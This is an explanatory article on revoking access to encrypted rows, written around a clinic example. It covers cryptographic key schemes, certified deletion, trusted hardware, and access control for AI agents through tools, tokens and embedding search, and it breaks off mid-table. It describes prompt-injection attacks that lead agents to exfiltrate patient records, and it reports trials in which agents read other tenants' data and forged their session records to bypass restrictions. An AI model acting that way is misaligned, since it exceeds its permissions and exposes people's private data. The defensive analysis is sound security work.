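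Garrison and colleagues conclude that the costs are "likely prohibitive" for organisations whose permissions change. Their timings alone hardly support this conclusion, since an organisation that removes someone every few days can spare 20 seconds of computing each time. The costs missing from those timings might change that, and more frequent revocations would. If a clinic gave an agent access for each task and revoked it afterwards, it could easily make 200 revocations a day, which would take over an hour at 20 seconds each.

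### Why writing still needs a gatekeeper

Encryption can prevent someone from reading a row but not from overwriting it. Anyone who can write to the storage could replace Ben's record with random data or with a genuine version from last year. In Garrison and colleagues' design, the storage provider therefore runs a small program that checks a digital signature before replacing a file.

A former member still has the role's old signing key and can still sign with it. So besides checking the signature, the gatekeeper also has to compare the key's version with a current list and check that the role may still write to the file. The gatekeeper never sees the file's contents, so the clinic trusts it with much less than a conventional database program.

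The provider could instead accept every write as a new version and leave readers to find the latest one with a valid signature. No gatekeeper would then have to approve writes, but readers would have to trust the provider to report the versions in the right order. Garrison and colleagues add that keeping old versions might reduce confidentiality somewhat, because former members could still have access to old keys.

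### Attempts to lower the cost

Much of the later work moves re-encryption from the owner to the server. In proxy re-encryption, the owner gives a partly trusted server a re-encryption key, which converts ciphertext from an old key to a new one without revealing the plaintext. *Multiparty Authorization for Secure Data Storage in Cloud Environments* (2025) recommends this because the owner would otherwise have to issue new keys and re-encrypt the data after every revocation.

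Garrison and colleagues had already found a difficulty with this idea. Proxy re-encryption is a public-key method, so a practical system would apply it to the wrapped keys and leave the data encrypted under the same symmetric key. A reader who saved that key could keep using it. Garrison and colleagues accept that this objection may not apply where every file is small enough to encrypt directly with a public-key method, but they doubt that there are many such cases. A database with very short rows might be one.

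Updatable encryption addresses the difficulty by having the server convert the encrypted data itself. Garrison and colleagues knew of a mathematical tool for this, but it was then at least as slow as the public-key methods they were trying to avoid. A more recent scheme for health records, *Inner-product Functional Encryption with Fine-grained Revocation for Flexible EHR Sharing* (2025), works similarly, although its readers obtain only weighted sums of the data. A central authority sends the server an update key, and the server multiplies each stored ciphertext by it to produce the next version. Users who still have access compute their own new keys. The owner doesn't have to download and re-upload the data, but the server still has to process every record, and the update doesn't affect anyone who saved an old ciphertext along with its key.

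Another way to save work is to batch revocations. *Revocation-Ready CP-ABE Key Management for Blockchain-Based IoT Data Sharing* (2026) compares changing all the keys after every revocation with changing them at fixed intervals. For M items, R revocations and E intervals, the first method requires M × R key updates and the second requires M × E. With 10,000 rows and 240 revocations in a day, hourly changes would reduce 2.4 million updates to 240,000, but a revoked reader's key could keep working for up to an hour, even on new data. Batching reduces the number of updates only when revocations outnumber intervals. With one revocation a day, hourly changes would require 24 times as many updates as changing the keys once.

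Most of this overhead arises because readers hold keys. Garrison and colleagues point out that an organisation could instead run its own server to check permissions, decrypt files and send plaintext to permitted readers, much as DBMask's proxy does. The system would then need only fast symmetric encryption, and the organisation could revoke a reader by changing one entry in a list. Kumar and colleagues rejected using this kind of trusted server in Membrane.

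## Why can revocation not recall a copy already read?

Suppose the radiologist reads Ben's record at eleven and copies two lines into a notebook. At noon the clinic deletes the wrapped key, re-encrypts the row and sets the storage server to reject the radiologist's requests. None of these steps changes the notebook, or what the radiologist remembers or has worked out from the record.

This limit does not depend on the encryption scheme, because a reader needs a row in plaintext to use it. The reader can then store that plaintext, or something computed from it, in a place the owner does not control. Revocation changes the owner's database, keys and access lists, but the reader no longer needs any of these to use the copy. If the owner revokes access to Ben's record at noon, a reader who already has a copy can still disclose whatever they could have disclosed before.

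Damiani and colleagues, who designed iPrivacy, concede that it is impossible "whatever the approach" to stop trusted users from keeping copies. Kumar and colleagues, who designed Membrane, accept that an owner cannot make an analyst "forget" data already granted.

The argument assumes that the reader has seen the plaintext and has somewhere to store it, and that copying leaves no trace. Most proposed solutions try to make one of these assumptions false.

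### What a deletion receipt can prove

The clinic could ask the radiologist to delete the row and send back a signed confirmation. But a dishonest radiologist could copy the row to a memory stick before deleting it, then send exactly the same message as an honest one, so the clinic cannot tell from the message whether a copy remains. Asking for a log of the deletion command or a hash of the row does not help, because the dishonest radiologist can produce those too. In *Proving Erasure*, Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) attribute the difficulty to the fact that nobody can detect the copying of ordinary digital information. A server therefore cannot prove that it kept no backup.

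A receipt can still be useful because it confirms that the request arrived, and a signed false statement might help the clinic in court if the copy ever turned up.

A device can better prove that it has erased data if it has nowhere to put a copy. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues studied this for cheap internet-connected devices that may contain malware, in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024). In their simplest protocol, a verifier sends the device enough random data to fill its memory and then asks for randomly chosen blocks of it. A device that answers correctly has almost no room left for what it held before. It could cheat by passing the random data and the questions to another computer, so earlier protocols required the verifier to isolate the device, for example in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead have the verifier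 time the answers, because a distant helper would be too slow.

Even this proof covers only one device at one moment. The device may have sent its old contents elsewhere before the test began, for example to a radiologist's home computer or cloud account.

### Watermarks

Damiani and colleagues said they were considering watermarks for databases. The owner hides identifying information in the data, for instance by changing the values slightly in a different way for each reader. If a copy surfaces, the owner can tell which reader it was given to.

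Watermarking does not let the owner recall a copy. The reader still has it and can use it privately, and as Coiteux-Roy and Wolf point out, the owner learns nothing until the leaked data appears somewhere. The main effect of watermarking is to discourage readers from passing copies on. A mark that depends on exact values would probably not survive a paraphrase, which is a serious weakness when the reader is software that summarises what it reads.

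### Forgetting the key to every encrypted copy

Many copies of a row sit in storage without anyone decrypting them. Deleting one key can make these copies unreadable, so they don't have to be deleted one by one.

Boneh and Lipton (1996), in *A Revocable Backup System*, applied this to backup tapes, which an organisation may keep for years in a cellar or at another site. Their system encrypts each file with a random key as it writes the file to tape. To erase the file from every tape, the user tells the system to delete the key, without mounting any of the tapes. The system can also delete keys on a schedule. If it generates a new key for a document each month and keeps twelve old ones, each backup of the document becomes unreadable after about a year.

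The method works only if nobody but the operating system knows the key, because a user who knew it could save it, or a court could order them to reveal it. The file of keys also needs a backup, since without one a disk crash would make every tape useless. But an ordinary backup of that file would preserve the keys that users wanted to forget. Boneh and Lipton therefore encrypt the key file with a new master key at each backup and destroy the previous master key. A forgotten key remains recoverable until the next backup, which is up to 24 hours if backups are daily.

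Someone must also keep the current master key safe, perhaps on paper, and reliably destroy the old one. In *File System Design with Assured Delete*, Perlman considers it difficult to keep keys safe for a time and then destroy every copy. The paper's design gives this job to an outside service that needs only minimal trust.

*Vanish*, a system that Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues presented in 2009, was designed to work without any such service. It encrypts a message with a random key, splits the key into shares and scatters them across a public network of more than a million computers, used mainly for file sharing. The network discards data after about eight hours. If recovering the key takes 45 of 50 shares, the message becomes unreadable once six shares are gone, without anyone having to delete anything.

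Collecting the shares before they expired turned out to be cheap. Computers on the network copied their data to neighbours, including new arrivals, so an attacker could join under many identities, change them every few minutes and record nearly everything. In *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2010), Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues used this method to recover the keys to more than 99% of messages. They estimated that the attack would cost $5,900 a year, compared with the $860,000 estimated in *Vanish*. The University of Washington team behind the system then strengthened the network and reported that attacks had become about a hundred times harder. If the cost rose by the same factor, the attack would cost $590,000 a year. Wolchok and colleagues doubted that defences on a public network could ever make it expensive enough.

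Even a secure version of *Vanish* could not recall what someone had already read. Geambasu and colleagues assume that people with legitimate access trust each other. In their example, Ann sends her friend Carla a vanishing email and has to trust Carla not to print it. *Vanish* and the revocable backup both protect against people who hold the ciphertext but were never meant to read it. The clinic benefits from this protection because destroying the one key to Ben's row makes every encrypted copy of the row unreadable, including the backups, provided no reader has saved the key.

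### Quantum certified deletion

*Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) drops the assumption that copying leaves no trace. It is physically impossible to copy an unknown quantum state perfectly, so a recipient can give up a quantum ciphertext in a way that is impossible with an ordinary one. Broadbent and Islam compare this to returning a locked safe. Someone who returns the safe before getting the key cannot use the key later to read the contents.

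The scheme uses two ways to encode a bit in a particle such as a photon. Measuring the particle in the encoding the sender used gives the bit, while measuring it in the other gives a random result and destroys the bit. The sender, Alice, prepares many particles and chooses the encoding of each at random. She uses the bits in one encoding to hide her message and records the bits in the other as a check. The recipient, Bob, does not know which encoding each particle uses.

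To delete the message, Bob measures every particle in the check encoding and sends Alice the results as ordinary bits. She accepts these results as a certificate of deletion if the check bits match her record. Bob's measurements have randomized the bits that hid the message, so the key is now useless to him.

If Bob measures everything in the message encoding instead, he has to guess the check bits and gets each one right half the time. With 20 check particles, he would pass about once in a million attempts. He could also try cheating on just a few particles. In a similar protocol by Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, a server could read one bit of the data and usually escape notice. Broadbent and Islam prevent this by hashing the hiding bits, so that knowing a few of them reveals essentially nothing about the message.

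This works only if Alice withholds the key until she has the certificate. If Bob had the key before then, he would know which particles carried the message and which were checks. He could measure each kind in its own encoding, which would let him read the message and still fill in the check values correctly. He could write random bits in the rest of the certificate, since Alice does not check those places. She would then accept the certificate even though Bob had read the message.

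No scheme can recall a copy already read, and *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) explains why. If decryption almost always gives the right answer, it hardly disturbs the ciphertext, so a reader can decrypt first and still produce a valid deletion certificate afterwards. The plaintext is then ordinary information that anyone can copy. Certified deletion could therefore cover a row that the radiologist's computer had stored encrypted without yet fetching the key, but not the record that the radiologist opened at eleven.

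*High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports a laboratory test of the basic protocol using photons. More recent work has reduced what the data's owner needs. In *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, Kalai and Raizes (2026) show how an owner with an ordinary computer and connection can store data on a quantum server and verify its deletion. The owner can also check that nobody has stolen a usable copy, or retrieve the data while deleting it from the server. The server still has to be a quantum computer, and the guarantee covers data that the server held without the key.

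Related research aims to take back keys. *Collusion-Resistant Quantum Secure Key Leasing Beyond Decryption* (2025) contrasts certified deletion, which withdraws access to data, with key leasing, which withdraws the ability to use a key. Key leasing might one day stop readers from using row keys they have saved, but it would not affect rows they had already decrypted.

### Keeping the plaintext inside a sealed program

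Trusted hardware can restrict where readers keep plaintext. In a trusted execution environment, a processor runs a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's operating system cannot read. The hardware can also sign a statement of which program it has loaded, which is called remote attestation. Before sending Ben's row, the clinic could check this statement to confirm that the program is one that wipes its memory when it finishes.

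*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an old problem in economics. An investor will not pay for an invention without seeing it, but has little reason to pay after seeing it. In the paper's design, the inventor's AI agent reveals the invention to the investor's agent inside the sealed environment. If the agents agree on a price, the program releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either agent declines, the program deletes the session.

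The protection does not cover what the program outputs, so an investor who buys the invention keeps it. At the clinic, a sealed scheduling agent could read Ben's whole record and release only an appointment time. Ending the session would then destroy everything the agent held except that time.

The clinic would have to trust several other parties. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one chipmaker's version of the technology, lists AMD, its firmware, and the company that hosts the machine, which must not physically tamper with it. Attestation proves which code the machine loaded but not that the code is correct, so a program with a bug that wrote patients' rows to an outside log would still pass attestation.

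In 2025, researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets through a device inserted between the machine and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that such attacks are harder to carry out in guarded data centres, because the attacker needs physical access to the hardware. But *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD's server processors.

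Stephenson and colleagues treat the risk of a breach as a question of price. They propose splitting a secret among environments from different providers, so that *k* of them would have to collude to recover it. Let *p* be the chance of detecting each provider's breach and *C* the penalty for each provider if they are caught. Collusion then does not pay as long as:

value of the secret ≤ *k* × *C* × (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ) / (1 − *p*)ᵏ

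With a penalty of $1 million and a 50% chance of detection, a single provider can safely hold a secret worth up to $1 million. If three providers would have to collude, the limit is $21 million. This reasoning works better for an invention with a market price than for Ben's record, because disclosure could harm Ben far more than it profited anyone.

### When the reader is an AI agent

Nobody can inspect the radiologist's memory or restore it to an earlier state, but an agent's operator may be able to do both, because everything the agent has read is in software. In *Conditional Recall*, Schlegel and Sun (2025) observe that people cannot verifiably forget, and they work out what artificial agents could gain from being able to commit to forgetting. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that looks for suitable blood donors. People might be reluctant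 to tell such a system their HIV status, so an ability to forget could make it more useful.

Reading a row does not change the model's weights, so if the operator restores the context, the agent's memory and every file the agent can reach to their state before the read, the agent should behave as if it had never seen the row. The argument that copies survive does not apply here, because the operator controls where the agent stores what it reads.

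Suppose the clinic runs both the agent and the model on its own machines. It saves the agent's complete state at eight, the agent reads Ben's row at nine, and the clinic revokes access at noon. The clinic can restore the state from eight and delete everything the agent has written since, along with any logs, caches and later backups that contain the row. The clinic would lose four hours of work on other patients, though the agent could redo that work without Ben's row.

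Cutting only Ben's row out of the noon context would be quicker, but what remains may still reflect the row. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) sets a stricter standard for stored data, requiring the data structures left after a deletion to be independent of what was deleted. If the agent moved Ben to the top of a list because of something in his record, the list fails this test even if it doesn't mention the reason. The state saved at eight passes if the agent had no access to the row before then.

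A reset works fully only if the operator controls every place the data has reached. If the clinic uses a model run by an outside provider, the provider receives the context at each step and may keep logs. The clinic can ask the provider to delete them, but it gets only the provider's word that it deleted them. Similarly, if another company operates the whole agent for the clinic, that company can reset the agent but can't prove that it kept no copy of the earlier state. Schlegel and Sun likewise point out that agents that promise to forget could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents it, and they suggest trusted hardware as the remedy.

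A reset also does not undo anything the agent has already sent out. The clinic can reset its own sub-agents along with the main one, but it cannot reset an agent at the hospital that received a summary of Ben's record at ten, or unsend an email to his physiotherapist. The restored agent would not remember that email and might send it again, so the clinic would need a separate record of what the agent had already done.

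## How could row keys govern the data an AI agent reads?

An agent can take the human reader's place in a row-key scheme without any change to the cryptography. The harder decisions are who counts as the reader when the agent works for somebody else, and which program should decrypt the row. The table matches the parts of the database model to the clinic's scheduling agent.

| Database model | The clinic's agent | Where the match is loose |
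|---|---|---|
| Owner | The clinic | Ben may also have a say over his own record |
| Reader | One session of the agent, working for a named member of staff | Software decrypts the row, and the model sees only the resulting text |
| Row | One patient's record | Embeddings and search results made from the record need the same permissions |
| Key service | A server, outside the agent's machine, that checks who is asking | It may decrypt rows itself instead of releasing keys |
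| Grant | An entry that lets this session use the key to Ben's row | A person may need access for years, an agent perhaps for one task |
| Revocation | Deleting that entry | The agent's context and memory keep what it has already read |

Researchers have built parts of this for agents. In *Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (2026), a user called Alice has three agents that she trusts to different degrees. When she wants one of them to use a website, she asks a key service to create a session key. The service releases the key only to an agent in a group that Alice has approved, and only once to each agent. The service can therefore block an agent only before it releases the key. If Alice changes her mind after that, something else has to stop the agent from using the key.

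*AgentCrypt* (2025) uses identity-based encryption with policy roles as the public keys. A key management system issues the matching decryption keys. At the clinic, a key for the role "scheduler" would decrypt everything encrypted for schedulers. To revoke one scheduling agent's access, the clinic would have to encrypt new rows for a differently named role and give the new key to the other agents, which amounts to lazy revocation.

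### Decrypting in the agent's own process

The clinic can let the agent's software fetch row keys and decrypt rows on the machine where it runs. The database then returns only ciphertext. Membrane uses this design for human analysts, and Kumar and colleagues prefer it partly because an attacker who takes over one analyst's machine gets only the data that analyst was allowed to see.

CipherStash, an encryption company, sells a version for agents. Brewer writes in *Whose query is this?* that each value in the database has its own key, which software can derive only from a permitted identity. The agent proves its identity and decrypts the values it has been granted. It can also pass on values it cannot decrypt, so a customer's address could pass through the agent encrypted and be readable only in the customer's own session. Brewer works for the company and reports no tests, so the article is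 evidence that such products are on sale but not that they work.

This arrangement is vulnerable because the agent's machine holds keys and outsiders can influence the agent. In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email, and the model follows them. If a hijacked agent can run programs or read files on its machine, it may be able to copy the keys stored there. It could then read every row whose key it has or can request. Revocation takes effect at the next key request, but it does not disable keys the agent has already saved.

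Suppose the agent reads Ben's row at eleven, the clinic revokes access at noon, and at one o'clock the agent opens an email with hidden instructions to send Ben's record to a stranger. The agent can decrypt the row again if the software saved the key for speed, but not if it discarded the key after use.

### Decrypting in the tool server

Most agents reach a database through a tool server, a program that offers operations such as "list appointments", runs the query and returns the result. If this server decrypts the rows, the agent never holds a key. A hijacked agent can still read whatever the server returns, which depends on how the server determines whose rows the agent may read.

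*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a commercial system that keeps many hotels' records in one database. Usually the caller names the hotel it wants, and the server checks that the caller's credential covers that hotel. This is safe for ordinary software, whose requests depend on its code, but a model's requests depend on everything in its context, including text from attackers. If a manager's credential covers 20 hotels, an attacker can get an agent the manager is using for one hotel to request records from the other 19, and every check will pass.

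Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 of them, the agent had a plausible pretext for reading another hotel's data. It tried 26 times, and the server granted every request. The researchers then removed the hotel from the tool's arguments and had the server take it from the session's credential, so the agent could not ask for another hotel. But in 12 of 56 trials, the agent bypassed this restriction by forging the record of which hotel it was working for, which the test had let it change. The record therefore needs a signature or other protection that the agent cannot forge.

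The clinic could use the same approach to limit an agent to one doctor's patients. The clinic would still have to let a scheduling agent specify which patient's appointment to move.

Revocation can take effect at the next tool call if the server requests the row key each time and does not keep decrypted results. It would probably take longer in the design that Baig and colleagues describe, because the server uses a signed token (a digital credential that the user's session presents) to determine what the user may read. If a token listed Ben at nine and lasted until five, deleting Ben from the clinic's records at noon would not change the token.

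When the agent requests Ben's row at one o'clock, a server that checks with the key service has no key to decrypt it, but one that relies on the morning's token still returns it.

### Decrypting in a separate service

The clinic can also keep the keys and make access decisions in a service that neither the agent nor the tool server controls. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway, on a different machine from the agent, that holds the access rules, a key for each user and the passwords for the tools. The user signs each message to the agent. When the agent requests a tool call, the gateway looks up which user the agent is working for and decides whether to allow the call before it runs.

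*Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) measured what the checks in such a service contribute. In the paper's design, the agent only proposes actions. A tool runs if the request carries a genuine signature, four fixed rules allow it, the program that will run it passes a check on its code, and a risk score from 0 to 100 is at most 75. The paper tested a prototype on 2,000 artificial requests, 1,093 of them attacks.

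Ordinary role-based permissions stopped 737 attacks. Adding a check that the data belonged to the requester's organisation raised this to 790. The remaining rules and the risk score raised it to 815 but also refused 26 of 555 legitimate requests. Checking signatures stopped eight more attacks, which used forged or transferred credentials. Because the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules, these figures are weak evidence of how well the system would stop real attackers. They do suggest that a clinic should get the simple organisation check right before it works on risk scores.

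With all the checks switched on, a typical decision took about 0.1 milliseconds, not counting the network, so speed is unlikely to be the main objection. Kumar and colleagues rejected such a server in Membrane because it would have to be constantly available and would be exposed to attack, and these objections are more serious. The service can also collect its own copies of the data. The *aiAuthZ* gateway stores messages and tool results, encrypted under a single master key, so if the clinic used it, that store would also contain Ben's row.

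A hijacked agent can read only what the current rules allow for the current user. Keys never leave the service, so revocation takes effect at the next request. At one o'clock, the service rejects any request to decrypt Ben's row.

In all three arrangements, though, the text that the agent read at eleven may still be in its context, and the agent could send it to the stranger. Moving decryption away from the agent only prevents it from reading the text again. For agents that handle email from the public, the separate service still seems the best of the three, because outsiders can influence such an agent far more easily than they can break into a well-guarded server. A batch job that reads only the clinic's own files has less need for a separate service.

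### What encryption adds to row-level security

The clinic could get much of this from row-level security, without encrypting anything. The database would check the access table at each query and refuse Ben's row after noon. A hijacked agent would get no more from the database than from a separate decryption service.

Encryption matters when someone reaches the data without going through the database's checks. Kumar and colleagues give the example of Capital One, where an attacker got past a firewall in 2019 and reached files in the bank's cloud storage containing 140,000 Social Security numbers. Someone who gets hold of a backup tape or a replica (a second copy of the database, kept for speed or safety) also bypasses those checks. If the rows are encrypted and the keys are stored elsewhere, the thief gets only ciphertext. If the database server also holds the keys, an attacker who takes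 over that server can read everything, and the encryption protects only against theft of the disks.

Row keys can also limit the damage from a faulty query. In the hotel system, a query could restrict reservations to one hotel and then look up the guests in a second table without any restriction. In the worst such case, 15.72% of the links led to a record belonging to another hotel, so the query would have revealed those guests' names and contact details. With row keys, the database would have returned the other hotel's records as ciphertext, and the agent's session would have had no right to the keys. This works only if the program that decrypts the rows has to request keys on behalf of a particular user. A tool server that stores every key would decrypt the other hotel's records too.

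Baig and colleagues found a similar difference between two ways of enforcing permissions without encryption. If the tool server applies the filter, any code that connects to the database without it can read every hotel's data, whereas the same code gets an error message if the database enforces the filter. Enforcing it in the database was also faster for users with many hotels. For a user with 20 hotels, the tool server's query took ten seconds because the database had stopped using its index of hotels, while a query in the form the database would enforce took 1.5 seconds. The researchers attributed most of this difference to a missing index, so other systems may not show the same difference.

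None of this protects plaintext that the agent is allowed to read. Ali and colleagues encrypted the records in their test, but the encryption stopped none of the attacks because none involved stolen storage. Of 130 simulated attempts to smuggle data out, 13 succeeded in every configuration because they used permitted tools on permitted data. The encryption was fast, with encrypting and decrypting a 192-byte message taking less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

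The clinic therefore has good reason to use both. Row-level security can control which rows a query returns, and row keys can protect the same rows wherever else they are stored.

### Whose permissions should apply

Suppose a receptionist who isn't allowed to see test results asks the agent for Ben's. The agent can read them because it also works for the doctors. If it answers, the receptionist gets around the clinic's rules without breaking into anything. Security researchers call such an agent a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem as an agent using its own permission to access something that the user instructing it isn't allowed to access. Its example is an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary.

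When a program serves all its users through one service account (a login that belongs to the program instead of a person), that account needs access to every row that any of them might ask about. Brewer describes a customer-support agent that connects this way. A customer emails to ask whether an order has shipped and adds an instruction to reply with every customer's email address. The resulting query is valid and the account is allowed to read the whole table, so the database returns the whole table.

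Service accounts also make revocation less precise. If the receptionist leaves the clinic at noon and the clinic closes her account, the agent's own access does not change, and it may keep answering in a session she left open. If the clinic wants to withhold Ben's row from just the agents working for her, the only grant it can delete is one that the rest of the staff also rely on.

Having the agent use the permissions of the person it is working for solves most of this. Closing the receptionist's account would then also stop any agent session that depends on it, as soon as something checks the account again. But a user's permissions can be far too wide for the task. Dr Lund may read her patients' psychotherapy notes, while an agent that books her appointments has no need to. A stricter rule would release a row only if both the user and the agent have permission:

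rows the session may read = rows the user may read ∩ rows the agent may read

The clinic could then revoke access either by removing Ben from Dr Lund's list or by removing psychotherapy notes from what any scheduling agent may see. An agent that runs overnight has no user present, so the clinic would have to give it its own permissions or name a person on whose behalf it works.

Even under the stricter rule, a hijacked agent can still read everything in the overlap. CipherStash's product has the same limit. Brewer admits that an agent working for one customer can still leak that customer's data.

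Systems can also mix up users by accident. Programs often reuse open database connections because opening a new one takes time. In the hotel system, the connection carries the list of hotels that the current user may see. If the next user gets the same connection before the list is updated, the database applies the wrong person's permissions, and nothing in the logs looks wrong. Baig and colleagues therefore open a new connection for every request. They measured the delay at 638 milliseconds over their network, about 21 times as long as a typical query, and they now think that reusing connections and resetting the list each time would have been better.

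### Search by embedding

Agents often find documents by meaning instead of by name. The software turns a question into an embedding and looks for the most similar stored embeddings, ignoring who is asking. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) tested this kind of search on 3,600 medical documents, divided equally among nine sets of permissions. Without access control, every one of 360 queries returned at least one document that the user was not allowed to see. About 86% of the returned passages were forbidden, close to the eight-ninths (89%) expected if the search ignored permissions.

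*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in programming, where a company may restrict each collection of code to certain staff and then build one search index over all of them. Staff can then use the index to read code they aren't allowed to open. The embeddings themselves are also sensitive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites work from 2023 showing that software can reconstruct most of a text from its embedding, and concludes that anyone who can read the store of embeddings can read the documents. Encrypting Ben's row therefore protects very little if the clinic leaves the row's embedding in plaintext.

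Ordinary encryption does not solve this, because the search has to compare embeddings, and ciphertext does not show which ones are similar. The clinic can encrypt the index on disk, but the search program needs the embeddings in plaintext while it runs. The program therefore has to enforce the same permissions that apply to the rows, and update them promptly when they change. If it copies the permissions when it builds the index each night, Ben's row stays searchable until the next build.

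Checking permissions after the search is simple but wasteful. If a role may read 5% of the documents, the program has to check about 200 results to find ten it may return. HoneyBee, a system by Zhong and colleagues, avoids much of this by dividing the documents into several smaller indexes. It starts with one index for all roles, then repeatedly takes the largest index that serves more than one role and moves a role out of it, along with every document that role may read. It copies documents that other roles also need, which takes up space. At each step, it chooses the role with the largest estimated speed gain per unit of extra storage, and it stops at a limit set by the owner.

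The benefit depends on how orderly the permissions are. HoneyBee's sixfold gain in speed for 1.4 times the storage came from a test with roles arranged in a hierarchy, like departments and their offices. For searches returning 100 results instead of ten, HoneyBee was at best 13.5 times as fast as row-level security, for 1.24 times the storage. When Zhong and colleagues assigned permissions at random, HoneyBee was only 1.3 times as fast for 1.9 times the storage. When users had up to nine roles each, row-level security was about as fast as giving every role its own index, because each user could read a larger share of the documents and the search discarded fewer results.

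A later design, described in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra, 2026), divides the documents more finely. It starts with one block for each exact combination of roles, then copies or merges blocks within a storage limit. Each query first searches the indexes that contain only permitted documents. It searches the mixed ones further only if they might hold a closer match than those already found. In tests with one role per query, the main version was between 8.7 and 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee. A simplified version was nearly as fast to search and much quicker to set up. With 10% extra storage, it built its indexes for a million embeddings in 39 seconds, compared with 79 minutes for HoneyBee.

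Han and colleagues also sketch how revocation would work. Suppose schedulers and receptionists may both find Ben's document, and the clinic revokes the schedulers' access. The program moves the document from the block for both roles to the block for receptionists alone, and changes only the indexes that contain exactly one of those blocks. In a single large index, by contrast, removing many documents can break the links that the search follows and force a complete rebuild. The researchers have not measured how long their method takes to revoke access.

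Other researchers have tried to give embeddings something like keys. Each set of permissions gets a secret transformation, which a trusted server applies both to the stored embeddings and to the queries. In one version, the server adds a marker of length *M* to each embedding, with markers for different sets at right angles to each other. The similarity of two ordinary embeddings is between −1 and 1, and a shared marker adds *M*². Leaving out a constant that affects all scores equally:

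score for a permitted document ≥ *M*² − 1

score for a forbidden document ≤ 1

If *M*² is greater than 2, every permitted document therefore ranks above every forbidden one. In the tests by Nouyep and colleagues, such methods reduced forbidden results to zero and increased the share of relevant permitted passages in the top ten from 28% to 44%, because forbidden ones no longer took up places. But the guarantee covers only the ranking, so if a user may read six documents and the program asks for ten results, the last four will be forbidden unless something else removes them.

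These transformations are much weaker than row keys. An attacker with both the original and transformed versions of 200 to 400 embeddings could approximate the other originals well enough to reproduce most search results. With up to 1,800 pairs, the attacker could also forge queries for a set of permissions they did not have. Getting such pairs would normally require help from the company that stores the embeddings. Even without any pairs, that company can see which embeddings share the same permissions, because the transformation puts the embeddings for each set of permissions in a separate cluster.

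It would be safer for the clinic if the search program returned only row numbers and a separate service decrypted the rows that both the user and the agent are allowed to read. Ben's row key would then still control access to his text. The search program would still have to apply the permissions itself, because if Ben's row comes up in a search for "missed insulin doses", the result reveals something about him to the agent even if his text is never decrypted.

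## What does revoking an agent's access to tools stop, and what continues?

A reader who has saved an encrypted row and its key can decrypt the row without contacting anyone. But an agent needs a service each time it sends a text message or moves an appointment, and the service can refuse the next call no matter what the agent has saved. Permission to use a tool should therefore be easier to withdraw than permission to read. However, a revocation may take some minutes to reach the service, which may already have accepted requests that it has not yet carried out.

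Suppose the clinic's agent messages patients through an outside company. At noon, the clinic revokes both the agent's permission to use this service and its access to Ben's row. The agent's message to Ben is still scheduled for 15:00.

### Access tokens and expiry

An agent's software usually shows that it has permission by sending an access token with each call. The token, or a record linked to it, specifies what the agent may do and when the permission expires. Many services use OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program act for a user without the user's password. An authorization server issues the tokens, and the services that run the tools accept them.

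If the authorization server has signed a token, a service can check it alone by verifying the signature and expiry time. This is quick and works even when the authorization server is unreachable. Alternatively, the service can ask the authorization server whether the token is still valid, which catches a revocation at the next call but adds a network request. In *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) consider revocation extremely hard or even impossible when services check tokens entirely offline. They think the delay of an online check is usually worth accepting.

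OAuth has a standard request, sent to the authorization server, for revoking a token before it expires. The revocation may reach some services later than others. A service that checks tokens without contacting the authorization server will keep accepting the revoked token until it expires, unless it receives notice of the revocation. OAuth access tokens typically last 15 to 60 minutes (Deochake, 2026, *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*).

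An organisation will probably need to revoke an agent's permissions much more often than an employee's. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists reasons including the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, a leaked credential, an unusual pattern of calls and a suspected prompt injection.

### How many calls get through

If services check only the expiry time, a simple formula gives the largest number of calls an agent can make after a revocation:

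calls after revocation = call rate × token lifetime

An agent that makes 10 calls a second with a five-minute token can make up to 10 × 300 = 3,000 calls after the clinic revokes the token. This worst case occurs when the clinic revokes the token just after issuing it. If the token has two minutes left, the agent can make 1,200 calls. A receptionist who clicks once every ten seconds could make at most 30 calls with the same five-minute token.

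The formula comes from *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026), which compares revoked permissions with outdated copies of data in a computer's memory caches. A token is a copy of a decision that was correct when the server issued the token. Chip designers have several ways to stop processors from using outdated copies, and Parakhin adapts four of them to revocation.

A lease is an ordinary token that works until it expires. With lazy checking, the agent's permission lasts until the next scheduled check with the authorization server. With eager revocation, the server immediately notifies every holder and waits for confirmation. The fourth strategy requires the agent to get a new token after *n* calls, which the server refuses to issue if the permission has been revoked.

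Parakhin simulated an agent that updates sales records at 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time, and revoked its permission at the start. The table shows the results beside a calculation for the clinic's agent, which makes 10 calls a second. The calculation assumes a token that lasts five minutes, a network delay of half a second, a check every 30 seconds and a limit of 50 calls.

| Strategy | Most calls after revocation | Parakhin's simulation | The clinic's agent |
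|---|---|---|---|
| Lease | rate × lifetime | 6,000 | 3,000 |
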